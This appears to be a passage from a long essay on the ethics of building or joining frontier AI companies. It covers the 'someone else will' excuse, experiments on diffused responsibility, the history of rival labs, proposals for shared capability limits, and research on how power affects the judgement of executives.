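Williams's objection also applies only to some people. George would be acting against his deepest commitments, but an engineer who has wanted to build thinking machines since the age of 12 would be acting on theirs, and would need a different reason to refuse. For people who do feel as George did, the example is a good reply to a recruiter who says they are obliged to join because the outcome would be better if they did.

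### "It makes no difference"

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), by the English philosopher Jonathan Glover, is probably the most careful treatment of the replacement claim, "if I don't do it, someone else will." Glover observed that most people are reluctant to take this argument very seriously, but he thought it very hard to fault, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

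Glover distinguished this excuse from another, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to have lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's bowl of beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, too little for any villager to notice. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to perceive still counts, and that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

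An engineer at an AI company therefore can't escape responsibility just because thousands of others work there. But the bandit example doesn't refute the replacement claim, because if one bandit stays home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans.

Glover responded by looking for consequences that the excuse leaves out. Refusing can affect other people even when it doesn't prevent the act. He thought that when someone shows moral independence, others feel less pressure to conform and become less reverent towards the powerful. An engineer who refuses may be replaced quickly but still make it easier for the next one to refuse. If enough engineers refuse, replacements become harder to find and q falls. The replacement claim is partly a prediction about what other people will do, and some of those people are basing their own decisions on the same prediction about everyone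 else.

Side effects can favour staying as well, and this is the best reply to Glover. Coxon's resignation set off a public argument within a day, but he had worked at two of the leading companies and wrote well. Most people who turn down a job do so unnoticed. Someone who takes the job may be able to argue against a dangerous release with the people deciding on it, which could have a larger effect than an unnoticed refusal. They may also fall silent once they have the chance to object. Glover gives people a reason to count the effects of refusing in public, but the total may not favour refusing.

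### Risking everyone without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi as a bridge begins to lift in front of them. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, but the driver does ask first. Häggström, writing just before the release of GPT-5, remarked that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of his eight billion fellow humans for their consent.

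Defenders of the control argument would add a drunk driver to the story, who is about to seize the wheel and jump anyway. The sober driver might then do better to jump than to get out. Häggström is unimpressed by this kind of reasoning. He writes that companies race because someone else would do it if they didn't, but that an explanation "is not automatically an excuse". He compares a company that reasons this way in pursuit of its own short-term interests to a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

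Carlsmith replied that in a prisoner's dilemma it can make sense to follow the rule you would want everyone to follow, as long as the other players are deciding in roughly the way you are. Some developers in the AI race have said or implied that they will continue whatever anyone else does. They won't match one company's restraint, so he thought the dilemma gave Anthropic no reason to shut down alone. It still gives the company a reason to seek an enforceable agreement that would also bind reckless developers, which Carlsmith supports.

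The objection about consent is harder to answer. Häggström admits that he can't simply borrow the rule from medicine, where each patient may refuse. If all eight billion people had a veto, no large project would ever go ahead, and technological progress would stop. If they don't, some will be exposed to the risk against their will. He therefore asks for democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and says that at present we have none of this. (His proposal has a gap of its own. American voters could consent to what American companies do, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere.)

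A builder can reply that nobody consented to the alternative either. If the first five premises are true, a careful company that stays out leaves the same eight billion people facing a greater risk without asking them. Doctors don't need permission to treat an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because they can assume the patient would agree.

This is a serious reply, but the public, unlike an unconscious patient, can be asked for its consent. Häggström cites polls suggesting that, at least in the West, a quiet majority wants to slow the race to superintelligence, so a company can hardly presume that people would agree. A doctor must also seek the patient's consent once the patient wakes up. Similarly, even if an emergency justifies acting without permission, those who act still have to help create a way for people to give or refuse it. In his September essay, Amodei called for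 democratic governments to help coordinate limits on the pace of AI and said that society must have a say in how people use the technology. These proposals partly meet that obligation, although he was by then running one of the companies that the limits would apply to.

Häggström also warns against accepting the danger one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing to develop AI. A company might treat that as the limit for each new model. But if every release carried a separate 2% risk, then after 35 releases, counting all companies, humanity would more likely than not be extinct (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). The control argument makes this mistake easier, since at each release the company can find that it has done slightly better than a worse rival.

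### Founding a company, joining one, or doing only safety work

The formula describes someone deciding whether to start a rival company. The founders add a competitor, so they have to answer for any race pressure it creates and any effect it has on q′ and d′, and their argument needs all six premises.

A person who joins an existing company has less to show than someone who founds one. The company will exist with or without them, so what matters is the difference between them and whoever would otherwise have been hired. Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world, because a leading company can share evidence of danger, set an example and support regulation, and he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He was less sure than he would have liked, and he noted that a proper comparison would also have to consider what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise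 be doing. But he didn't think his decision to join depended on whether Anthropic was good for the world. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so working for a harmful company usually does harm. Some people can still do more good than harm inside one, and he believed he knew several.

He joined Anthropic partly because it wanted him to help write the description of Claude's character and values, and he thought his training as a philosopher suited him unusually well to that work. He also wanted to see firsthand an industry he had spent years writing about from a distance. But he recognized that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore what their makers wrote, in which case writing it better won't help much. He gave this objection some weight, and also worried that Anthropic was absorbing too many of the people who care about AI safety. He took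 precautions against being swayed by his employer and said he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake.

Carlsmith noticed how easily people can argue that others will build the technology anyway when they only want to be part of the action. He was also wary of any justification that depended on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. This reservation is significant because a careful leader would probably matter most when being careful is expensive.

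Safety researchers need to assume the least to justify their jobs. They need to believe only that the company will carry on without them and that their work helps more than it hurts, even if they think nobody should build the technology. Their choice is more like joining a weapons laboratory to stop it leaking than like the choice George the chemist faces in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, between making weapons and staying unemployed.

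Even so, safety work can have side effects that increase the total risk. In the first column of the table, if a company's safety team lowers m from 12% to 11%, the total risk falls by 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.29 percentage points. But if the same work also makes the models more pleasant to use and easier to sell, and the extra competition raises d′ by half a percentage point, that adds 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.005, or 0.33 points, so the total risk rises slightly. People in AI safety have argued about a similar problem for years. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that they often disagreed about whether training models on human ratings of their answers, which also made the models more valuable, "really" counted as safety research. The company maintained that it did, because later safety techniques built on it.

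The benefit is larger if rivals adopt the team's methods. Lowering d′ by one point cuts the risk by 0.67 points, more than twice as much as lowering m by one point, because in this example the rivals are more than twice as likely to lead. So a safety researcher who accepts the control argument should care a good deal about whether the company lets them publish.

These differences matter for the exchange in September 2026. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone whose work on pretraining was speeding it up, but if Hubinger left, it would lose someone who works on alignment and is trying to make it safer. Even if they agreed about every number in the table, Coxon could be right to leave and Hubinger could be right to stay.

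## Why that argument persuades more than its evidence warrants

People who were sure enough of the control argument have founded one AI company after another, perhaps partly because the argument would be attractive whether or not it was sound. With numbers this uncertain, one might expect well-informed people to disagree about it and to hold their opinions tentatively.

Most reasons for doing something dangerous get weaker as the danger grows, but this one gets stronger. If every chance of catastrophe in the first column of the table were twice as high, entering would lower the risk by about 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.3. An engineer who accepts the argument can therefore read an alarming paper about AI in the evening and go to work the next morning with a greater sense of urgency. (In the second column, where entry does harm, the harm would double too. The paper gives no hint about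 which column the engineer is in.)

The argument also flatters the people who use it, because it requires them to believe that they are more careful than whoever would take their place. People easily believe such things about themselves. In a survey that the psychologist Ola Svenson published in 1981, 88% of the American students thought they drove more safely than their group's median driver. If each of five AI companies believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong.

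The argument also persuades people because it supports work that many of them already wanted to do. Its proponents usually compare building the technology only with staying out, but someone worried about careless rivals could also campaign for laws to restrain them, or develop safety methods and give them away.

Finally, almost anything that happens can seem to confirm the argument. If a rival behaves recklessly, supporters can say the world needs a careful company, and if the rival behaves well, they can credit the careful company's example. They can also say that the company must speed up to have any influence if it is behind, or protect its lead if it is ahead.

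Firefighters could say much the same about themselves. Danger is their reason to go in, the job is flattering, and many of them love it. But they find out within hours whether they have put the fire out, and a town would soon notice if its brigade made fires worse. People who build a dangerous technology get no such feedback, so the argument's appeal can easily persuade them even when evidence is missing.

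### When refusing seems to make no difference

Economists have tested how the replacement claim affects people when some real harm is at stake. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to let mice die. Participants first watched a video of the gassing and learned that a mouse they saved would live for about two years. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as participants found out afterwards.)

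Of the 124 people who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group had chosen, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% of people took it, and every group lost all its mice. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two percentages about one time in 25.

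People were more likely to take the money if they thought their choice wouldn't matter, and it almost certainly wouldn't. One person's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven refused too. With 41.4% of people refusing, the chance that all seven would refuse was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%.

The same team repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. Participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, which means they believed the replacement claim less than they should have. Spectators with nothing at stake overestimated that chance by about as much, so the participants don't seem to have exaggerated their powerlessness to excuse themselves.

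That suggests people who say "someone else will" are not always fooling themselves. The claim was true in these groups, but only because so many people were willing to take the money, and if all eight had refused, eight mice would have lived.

People in groups became more selfish with experience. When the groups made the charity decision again, knowing how the first round had ended, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Among people deciding alone, it hardly changed. In another 30 groups, people decided one at a time and could see the earlier choices. Those who went first kept the money about as often as people deciding alone (43.3%), but once anybody had kept it, about 95% of those who came later did the same. In the second round, 76.7% of the first movers kept it. Still, of the people in the mouse groups who felt certain that refusing would achieve nothing,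 17.9% refused.

AI companies expose people to a risk of death rather than certain death, which may also make the decision easier. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2016) let 110 people choose any probability from 0% to 100% that a mouse would die, and paid them that percentage of €20. Of these people, 31.8% chose a probability between the two extremes. Only 30.9% spared the mouse for certain, compared with 42.7% of people who had to choose between sparing it and taking the full €20, though this difference could be due to chance. Those who chose an intermediate risk took 42 seconds on average to decide, compared with 25 to 30 for the others, which suggests they felt torn. A partial risk may have let them take some of the money and still think fairly well of themselves.

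### An excuse that didn't apply

The replacement claim was true in Bonn, but people also seem to respond to it when it is irrelevant. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 Germans to make three shopping decisions, including one between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey that emits 156 kilograms less carbon dioxide. Nobody travelled, but the researchers picked a fifth of the participants at random and gave real consequences to one of each person's choices. If that choice was the flight, the participant received the €25 difference, and if it was the train, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by 156 kilograms.

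Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, and others read that their seat might stay empty. In the preliminary results, both remarks led to more high-carbon choices, and the empty seat had the larger effect. The two remarks imply opposite things about what other people will do. Neither was relevant to the donation, which nobody else was going to make in the participant's place. Perhaps participants answered as if the trip were real, but if they had been checking whether the excuse fitted the actual stakes, it should have had no effect.

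Social disapproval can weaken the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied people who could turn down a profitable deal for ethical reasons but knew that a competitor might then take it. They concluded that a clear norm of moral conduct may limit the excuse's effect. Agreeing with a norm is evidently not enough, since Danzer and Holzmann also describe a market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which moral behaviour collapsed completely even though participants agreed with a norm that condemned what they were doing. AI doesn't have a clear norm in any case, since an engineer who joins a leading company will probably get more praise than criticism.

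Onlookers also seem to accept something like the excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about an imaginary village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship together. The more easily the village could have replaced a worker, the less responsible participants considered that worker for the ship. The workers completed the ship in every case, so the experiments show how people assign credit, and people may assign blame differently.

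If blame works the same way, builders who accept the control argument can take much of the credit for any safety and little of the blame for the danger. They deserve little blame because someone else would make the technology anyway, and much credit because few others would be as careful. Both claims may be true, which makes this division of credit and blame hard to object to.

All these experiments involved small stakes, so it is hard to say how well their results apply to people who build AI. A larger harm should make people more reluctant. Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% of their participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. But AI researchers stand to gain far more than €10, and they have years to get used to the idea that refusing is pointless. The experiments also tested only the replacement claim, and participants in Bonn could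 not argue that they would kill the mice more humanely than someone else would.

Politicians have made a similar argument about weapons. In 2016, when British MPs wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen, the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, answered that other Western countries would happily take over the trade with fewer scruples about humanitarian law. Falk and colleagues, who cite this example, also quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud. He said that if he had refused, Enron would have found somebody else, "but that doesn't excuse it". People clearly use the argument when the stakes are high, but we can't tell from a quotation whether it changed what they did.

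### A succession of careful companies

In AI, people have been using the argument against one another for more than 20 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, first aimed to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. By about 2003 its founders had realised that such AI would not automatically be good, and planned to build a safe version themselves. In a 2011 video Yudkowsky summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

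He also unintentionally helped a competitor get started. *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) reports that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 introduced Shane Legg to the idea of AGI. Yudkowsky later provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel, and in 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought four years later.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a response to Google. Its founders thought a non-profit would be the most trustworthy body to build AGI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He made the replacement claim and hinted at a better owner, but didn't address there whether a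 second laboratory would make the first one hurry.

That email became public through the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission. The case went to trial in 2026. Another email dates from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control of AGI. Musk feared that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, would create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever said he and Brockman shared this fear, so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email, he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

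So within two years of starting OpenAI to keep Google from controlling AGI, its founders were worried that one of them would end up controlling it. The emails are better evidence of this than anyone's later recollections, although lawyers chose which ones to emphasise. The trial did not settle who had been right, because the case was decided on the grounds that Musk had sued too late.

More companies followed. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated xAI the same month to compete with OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its work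 from commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned that May, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

The suspicion is mutual. In an August 2026 podcast interview, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). People believed he was referring to Amodei, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

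Everyone who left a supposedly careful company because it had disappointed them had seen good intentions give way under pressure, and their next company would face much the same pressure. That experience should have lowered their confidence in their own future caution as well as in their former employer's. Each founder may still have been right about the previous company. The control argument also did not create the whole race, since Meta and the Chinese laboratories had other reasons to enter it.

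In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests the company's plans to restructure, quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The promise fits the control argument well, because anyone who cares only about a safe outcome should be content to let a careful rival win. Eight years after the charter, the leading companies are still competing, which suggests either that none of them trusts the others enough or that they also care about who wins.

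### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, was arguing against MIRI's plan by 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of AI. He raised his objections again in 2025 because he thought they also applied to today's companies. Dai thinks the plan was a bad one even for someone who didn't yet know that alignment would turn out to be hard, which is the reason people usually give for its failure.

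His main reason is that some safety problems are hard to see, and a small team in a hurry is poorly equipped to find them. He compares this to cryptography, where researchers publish mathematical proofs that a system is secure and the whole field tries to break it. Some of these systems have still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof rested on a false assumption. A secretive group racing to build AI would face a harder problem with fewer people checking its work, and it might check its solution four times and miss the same mistake each time.

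One person replied with a careful version of the control argument. Nobody should build AGI, but if someone is going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, though only if you have found a way to make it safe. The same person thought other people's overconfidence was not enough reason to reject such a plan, because that reasoning would also rule out justified confidence. Many amateurs wrongly think their software is secure, but experts can still know that a system is secure against certain kinds of attack.

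Dai would not accept even this careful version, because it doesn't account for people's tendency to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil or reckless. People who follow the argument have to compare themselves with others, which they are likely to do badly, and then risk everyone's life on the answer. Dai also said he would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers could examine a design over years or decades, but a project that depends on speed and secrecy can't allow that.

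Someone else, who called their comment about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy, thought Dai's other complaints were true but unavoidable, because whoever builds AGI will overlook hidden problems, gather dangerous amounts of power and put the world at risk without its consent. The commenter thought an international project might be fairer but wouldn't be any safer. They also doubted that MIRI's plan had sped up the race much, since DeepMind probably never saw MIRI as a serious competitor. The warnings about superintelligence may have sped it up more, by making the subject exciting.

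If the danger is equally bad whoever builds AGI, however, then d′ and m are nearly the same, and a careful builder can do little to reduce it. Anyone who uses this reply to defend MIRI against the charge of having made things worse must therefore give up the claim that it could have made them better. Dai's point about bias is harder to apply, because it gives everyone a reason to trust their own carefulness less without establishing how much less, and some company must be the most careful.

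### Who would accept a joint limit

Someone who builds a dangerous technology only because others will should want a limit that binds everyone. A builder who opposes any such limit, or insists on conditions that nobody could meet, probably has another reason for building. Supporting a limit, as in the July letter, is weaker evidence that the builder's stated reason is the real one. This test works better for Carlsmith, who ought to welcome a halt, than for Amodei, who also builds for the benefits and could consistently prefer a slower pace to a halt.

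In November 2026 the companies began to discuss what a limit might measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

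Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Publishing them had a real but modest downside for OpenAI.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show that their safeguards work before going beyond each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

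Much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If the companies decide, a limit that loosens as confidence grows will restrain them only while they doubt themselves, so it won't guard against overconfidence as it is supposed to.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. A company that had reached a limit on perplexity alone could therefore keep making its models more capable in that stage.

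That is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but a company that wanted no limits could find a good objection to every measure suggested. In Anthropic's favour, Kaplan presented the drawbacks as problems a full system of limits would have to solve, and released data the company could have kept private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Any enforceable limit would need inspectors of roughly this kind.

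As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposed a set of promises that each company would make for itself. Such promises should not satisfy anyone who believes the control argument. If rivals are so reckless that a careful company has to stay in the race, they can't be trusted to observe a voluntary limit, and only the careful company would keep its word. Believers in the argument should therefore insist on enforcement more than anyone, as Amodei partly did when he asked governments to help coordinate the pace.

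It also matters who would have to stop first. A company in second place has a selfish reason to support a limit that halts the leader, as the leader does to support one that freezes everyone in place. Support would be most convincing from a leading company that agreed to wait at the limit while its rivals caught up.

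## What holding power does to judgement

Whether a company would really wait at a limit depends on a few people at the top. They control enormous budgets, and most of the people they talk to work for them. Psychologists have long suspected that holding power distorts how people see danger, and they have studied three ways it might do so. Powerful people may think they can control things they can't. They may be too sure of their own opinions, even about matters nobody controls. They may also get worse advice, partly because they listen less and the people below them say less.

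A person can make any one of these mistakes without the others. Suppose a chief executive is about to release an AI model. If they wrongly think the company can always rein the model in later, they are overestimating their control. If they are 95% sure of a safety assessment when the evidence supports only 70% confidence, they are overconfident. And an executive with excellent judgement will still get the decision wrong if nobody tells them that the model failed a test.

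### Dice and lottery tickets

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over outcomes that depend mostly or entirely on other things. Langer (1975) predicted in *The Illusion of Control* that people would show this tendency when a game of chance had some features of a game of skill, such as an opponent or a choice to make.

Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, letting some choose their ticket and assigning tickets to the others. When she later asked the workers what price they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of her lotteries, in which some people learned their ticket's three numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds.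 Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

In 2009 Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky published experiments linking this illusion to power. In one, some participants wrote about a time they had power over somebody, and others about a time somebody had power over them. They then predicted the roll of a die and chose whether to roll it themselves or let another person do it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group. Fast called this "a classic measure" of the illusion, since a fair die has the same odds whoever throws it.

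Choosing to roll the die costs nothing, though, so it is weak evidence that participants falsely believed they could influence the result. Power might simply make people more inclined to act. The evidence would be stronger if participants had paid to roll, or had given higher odds of a correct prediction when they rolled.

Later experiments have also cast doubt on Langer's own results. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and three colleagues, who tried to reproduce the lottery effect and related findings in four experiments and failed in all four. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, the reason was that some people already thought certain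 tickets were better and picked those.

So a choice between identical tickets probably doesn't create an illusion of control, which removes one of the main supports for the die experiment. Powerful people may still misjudge their control. The head of an AI company, unlike a lottery player, controls a great deal, including which models the company trains and when it releases them. Someone used to giving orders that work could overestimate how far that control extends, for example to rivals or to a stolen copy of a model. Experiments with dice or lottery tickets can't test for that.

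### Betting on one's own opinion

*Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (Fast and colleagues, 2012) describes five experiments in which power led people to make overconfident decisions and lose money. Three used a writing task, one measured the power people had at work, and one gave people high- or low-power roles. Feeling powerful, rather than being in a good mood, accounted for the effect. The effect disappeared when powerful people weren't thinking about their power or had been made to feel incompetent at the job that gave it to them.

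Overconfidence can make a bad bet look good. Suppose someone is 80% sure of an answer, but people like them are right only 60% of the time in such cases. If they are offered a bet that pays $1 if they are right and costs $2 if they are wrong, they expect to gain 40 cents (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) but will lose 20 cents on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). This happens even though their arithmetic is correct and they don't believe they can change the answer.

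The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured overconfidence in chief executives, who have real power and their own money at stake. Companies pay chief executives partly in share options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed now. If that price is $100 and the shares rise to $167, using an option makes a profit of $67. Most of an executive's wealth and prospects already depend on the company, so a cautious one should usually take the profit and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held options well past the point where a cautious executive would have used them, for example until the options' final year.

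A 2008 paper on large American companies from 1980 to 1994 found that overconfident chief executives had about 65% higher odds of buying another company. Investors also liked these purchases less. The buyer's shares fell by about 0.9% when the deal was announced, compared with 0.1% for other chief executives' deals. The overconfident executives had held on to their stock options, but on average they would have done about as well by selling and putting the money in an index fund, which suggests they weren't holding on because they knew good news was coming.

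This is the best evidence that overconfidence in chief executives leads to costly decisions. It doesn't show that power makes people overconfident, because Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives with other chief executives, who had just as much power. Their measure also captures only optimism about a company, which is one part of overconfidence. An AI executive could be very optimistic about the share price and have no particular opinion about whether the safety team is right.

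### Listening less and hearing less

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports the best-known experiments on whether powerful people take advice, but relying on them would be unwise. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her co-authors have used the Many Co-Authors project to record who collected the data for their joint work. None of this is evidence against the advice experiments in particular, and the answer doesn't depend on them.

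Professionals who feel more powerful take less advice, according to their co-workers, seemingly in part because they are more confident. In experiments with other participants, people with more power also relied more on their first estimates. Discounting advice is reasonable for someone who knows more than their advisers, but the powerful participants ended up less accurate, so they discounted it too much.

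People around a powerful person can make things worse by keeping quiet. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that people with little power tend to feel more fear and distress and hold back from speaking. Even mild reluctance can stop bad news when it has to pass through several layers of management. If each of four managers passes a warning upwards 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). From what they have heard, the chief executive may then reasonably conclude that there is little to worry about.

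The heads of AI companies must hear plenty of warnings about the general dangers of AI. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Amodei almost certainly heard about it. Reporting one worrying test result a week before a scheduled launch, when the result might be a fluke, takes a different kind of courage.

### What has held up

Many of these findings depend on the writing task that Fast used, which psychologists call power priming. It is cheap, and it lets researchers randomly assign people to feel powerful or powerless. But participants don't acquire any power, and because they write about power before researchers observe their behaviour, they may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly.

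*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters with just over 1,600 people. Some did the writing task. Others took part in groups of seven, in which one person shared out lottery tickets among five others while the seventh looked on. The person with the tickets had a little real power, but the instructions didn't mention it. Afterwards, 39% of those who did the writing task could identify the hypothesis, that power increases risk-taking, compared with 20% of those in the ticket groups. When the researchers also left out a question about how powerful people felt, the figure for the ticket groups was 7%.

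Power did make people describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. It had no detectable effect when money was at stake. In one task, people pumped up a virtual balloon, earning a point with each pump but losing that balloon's points if it burst. In the other, they chose between a sure payment and an even chance of $7 or nothing. Powerful people took about as much risk as everybody else in both. (A few minutes in charge of some lottery tickets may, of course, do less to a person than ten years in charge of a company.)

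The writing task may also have become less effective because participants had seen it so often. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019) used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to repeat work by Fast and colleagues. The participants disliked the task, and it didn't improve their mood as expected. Another way of making people feel powerful did reproduce the original findings. Khademi and colleagues cite Rinderknecht's finding that 41% of participants came across such tasks at least once a week.

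Researchers who use the task explain the failures differently. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, found that the task worked only if people could easily remember an occasion when they had been powerful. When remembering was hard, the effects shrank or tended to reverse. Overall, recalling power made people more confident, but not more disobedient or more willing to break the speed limit. If this explanation is right, the task has no dependable effect on conduct, because a researcher can't know in advance how easily people will remember.

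In their data on confidence, a separate group who recalled neither kind of experience came out roughly halfway between the powerful and the powerless. So about half of the difference may have come from powerless people losing confidence. Most studies couldn't have detected this. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64.4% compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. More than half of those studies still credited the result to high power. So when an executive is calmer about a risk than a junior engineer, the research gives little reason to assume that the executive is the one who is wrong.

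The case that power does change people rests mainly on a much larger body of work. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people to test a theory that power makes people focus on rewards and lack of power makes them focus on threats. The results supported the theory. Power was associated with more positive feelings and less inhibited behaviour, and feelings explained more of the behaviour than thoughts did. However, combining studies doesn't remove a flaw that many of them share, and power could be associated with boldness because bold people get promoted.

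According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, that analysis also found that power increases attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats. This fits fairly well with people who accept that AI is dangerous and build it anyway. They may see the threat about as clearly as anyone else but pay more attention to the reward.

Holding a powerful position and feeling powerful can have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, combined 245 samples and found that actual power makes people bolder by making them feel powerful, but also directly makes them more inhibited. Feeling powerful predicted behaviour better than having power did. Perhaps some people in high office feel burdened by their responsibility, which a writing task wouldn't reproduce.

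The best-supported finding is that power makes people feel better and more confident, and it probably makes them somewhat bolder. Körner and Schütz reviewed experiments on "power poses" and found that standing tall made people feel more confident, but its effect on their behaviour almost vanished once the review allowed for unpublished studies. The evidence that power creates an illusion of control is much weaker, and nobody has shown that power makes people misjudge a technological danger.

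### Whether power changes people

David Owen, a doctor who had been British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that power can bring on something like a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They drew on biographies of American presidents and British prime ministers from the previous hundred years. The signs they listed include contempt for advice and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. On their account, the condition develops in office and usually fades afterwards. The syndrome remains a proposal, because biographers know how events turned out and describe a leader who ignored advice and was right as resolute.

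A simpler explanation is that confident people are more likely to gain power. Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported in 2012 that overconfident members of groups gained higher status, apparently because others mistook their confidence for ability. Companies may also select for optimists, as discussed in the section on organisations. This explanation can't account for the results of experiments that assign power at random, but the most careful of those experiments found only small effects. Real leaders may well have had much of their confidence before they gained power.

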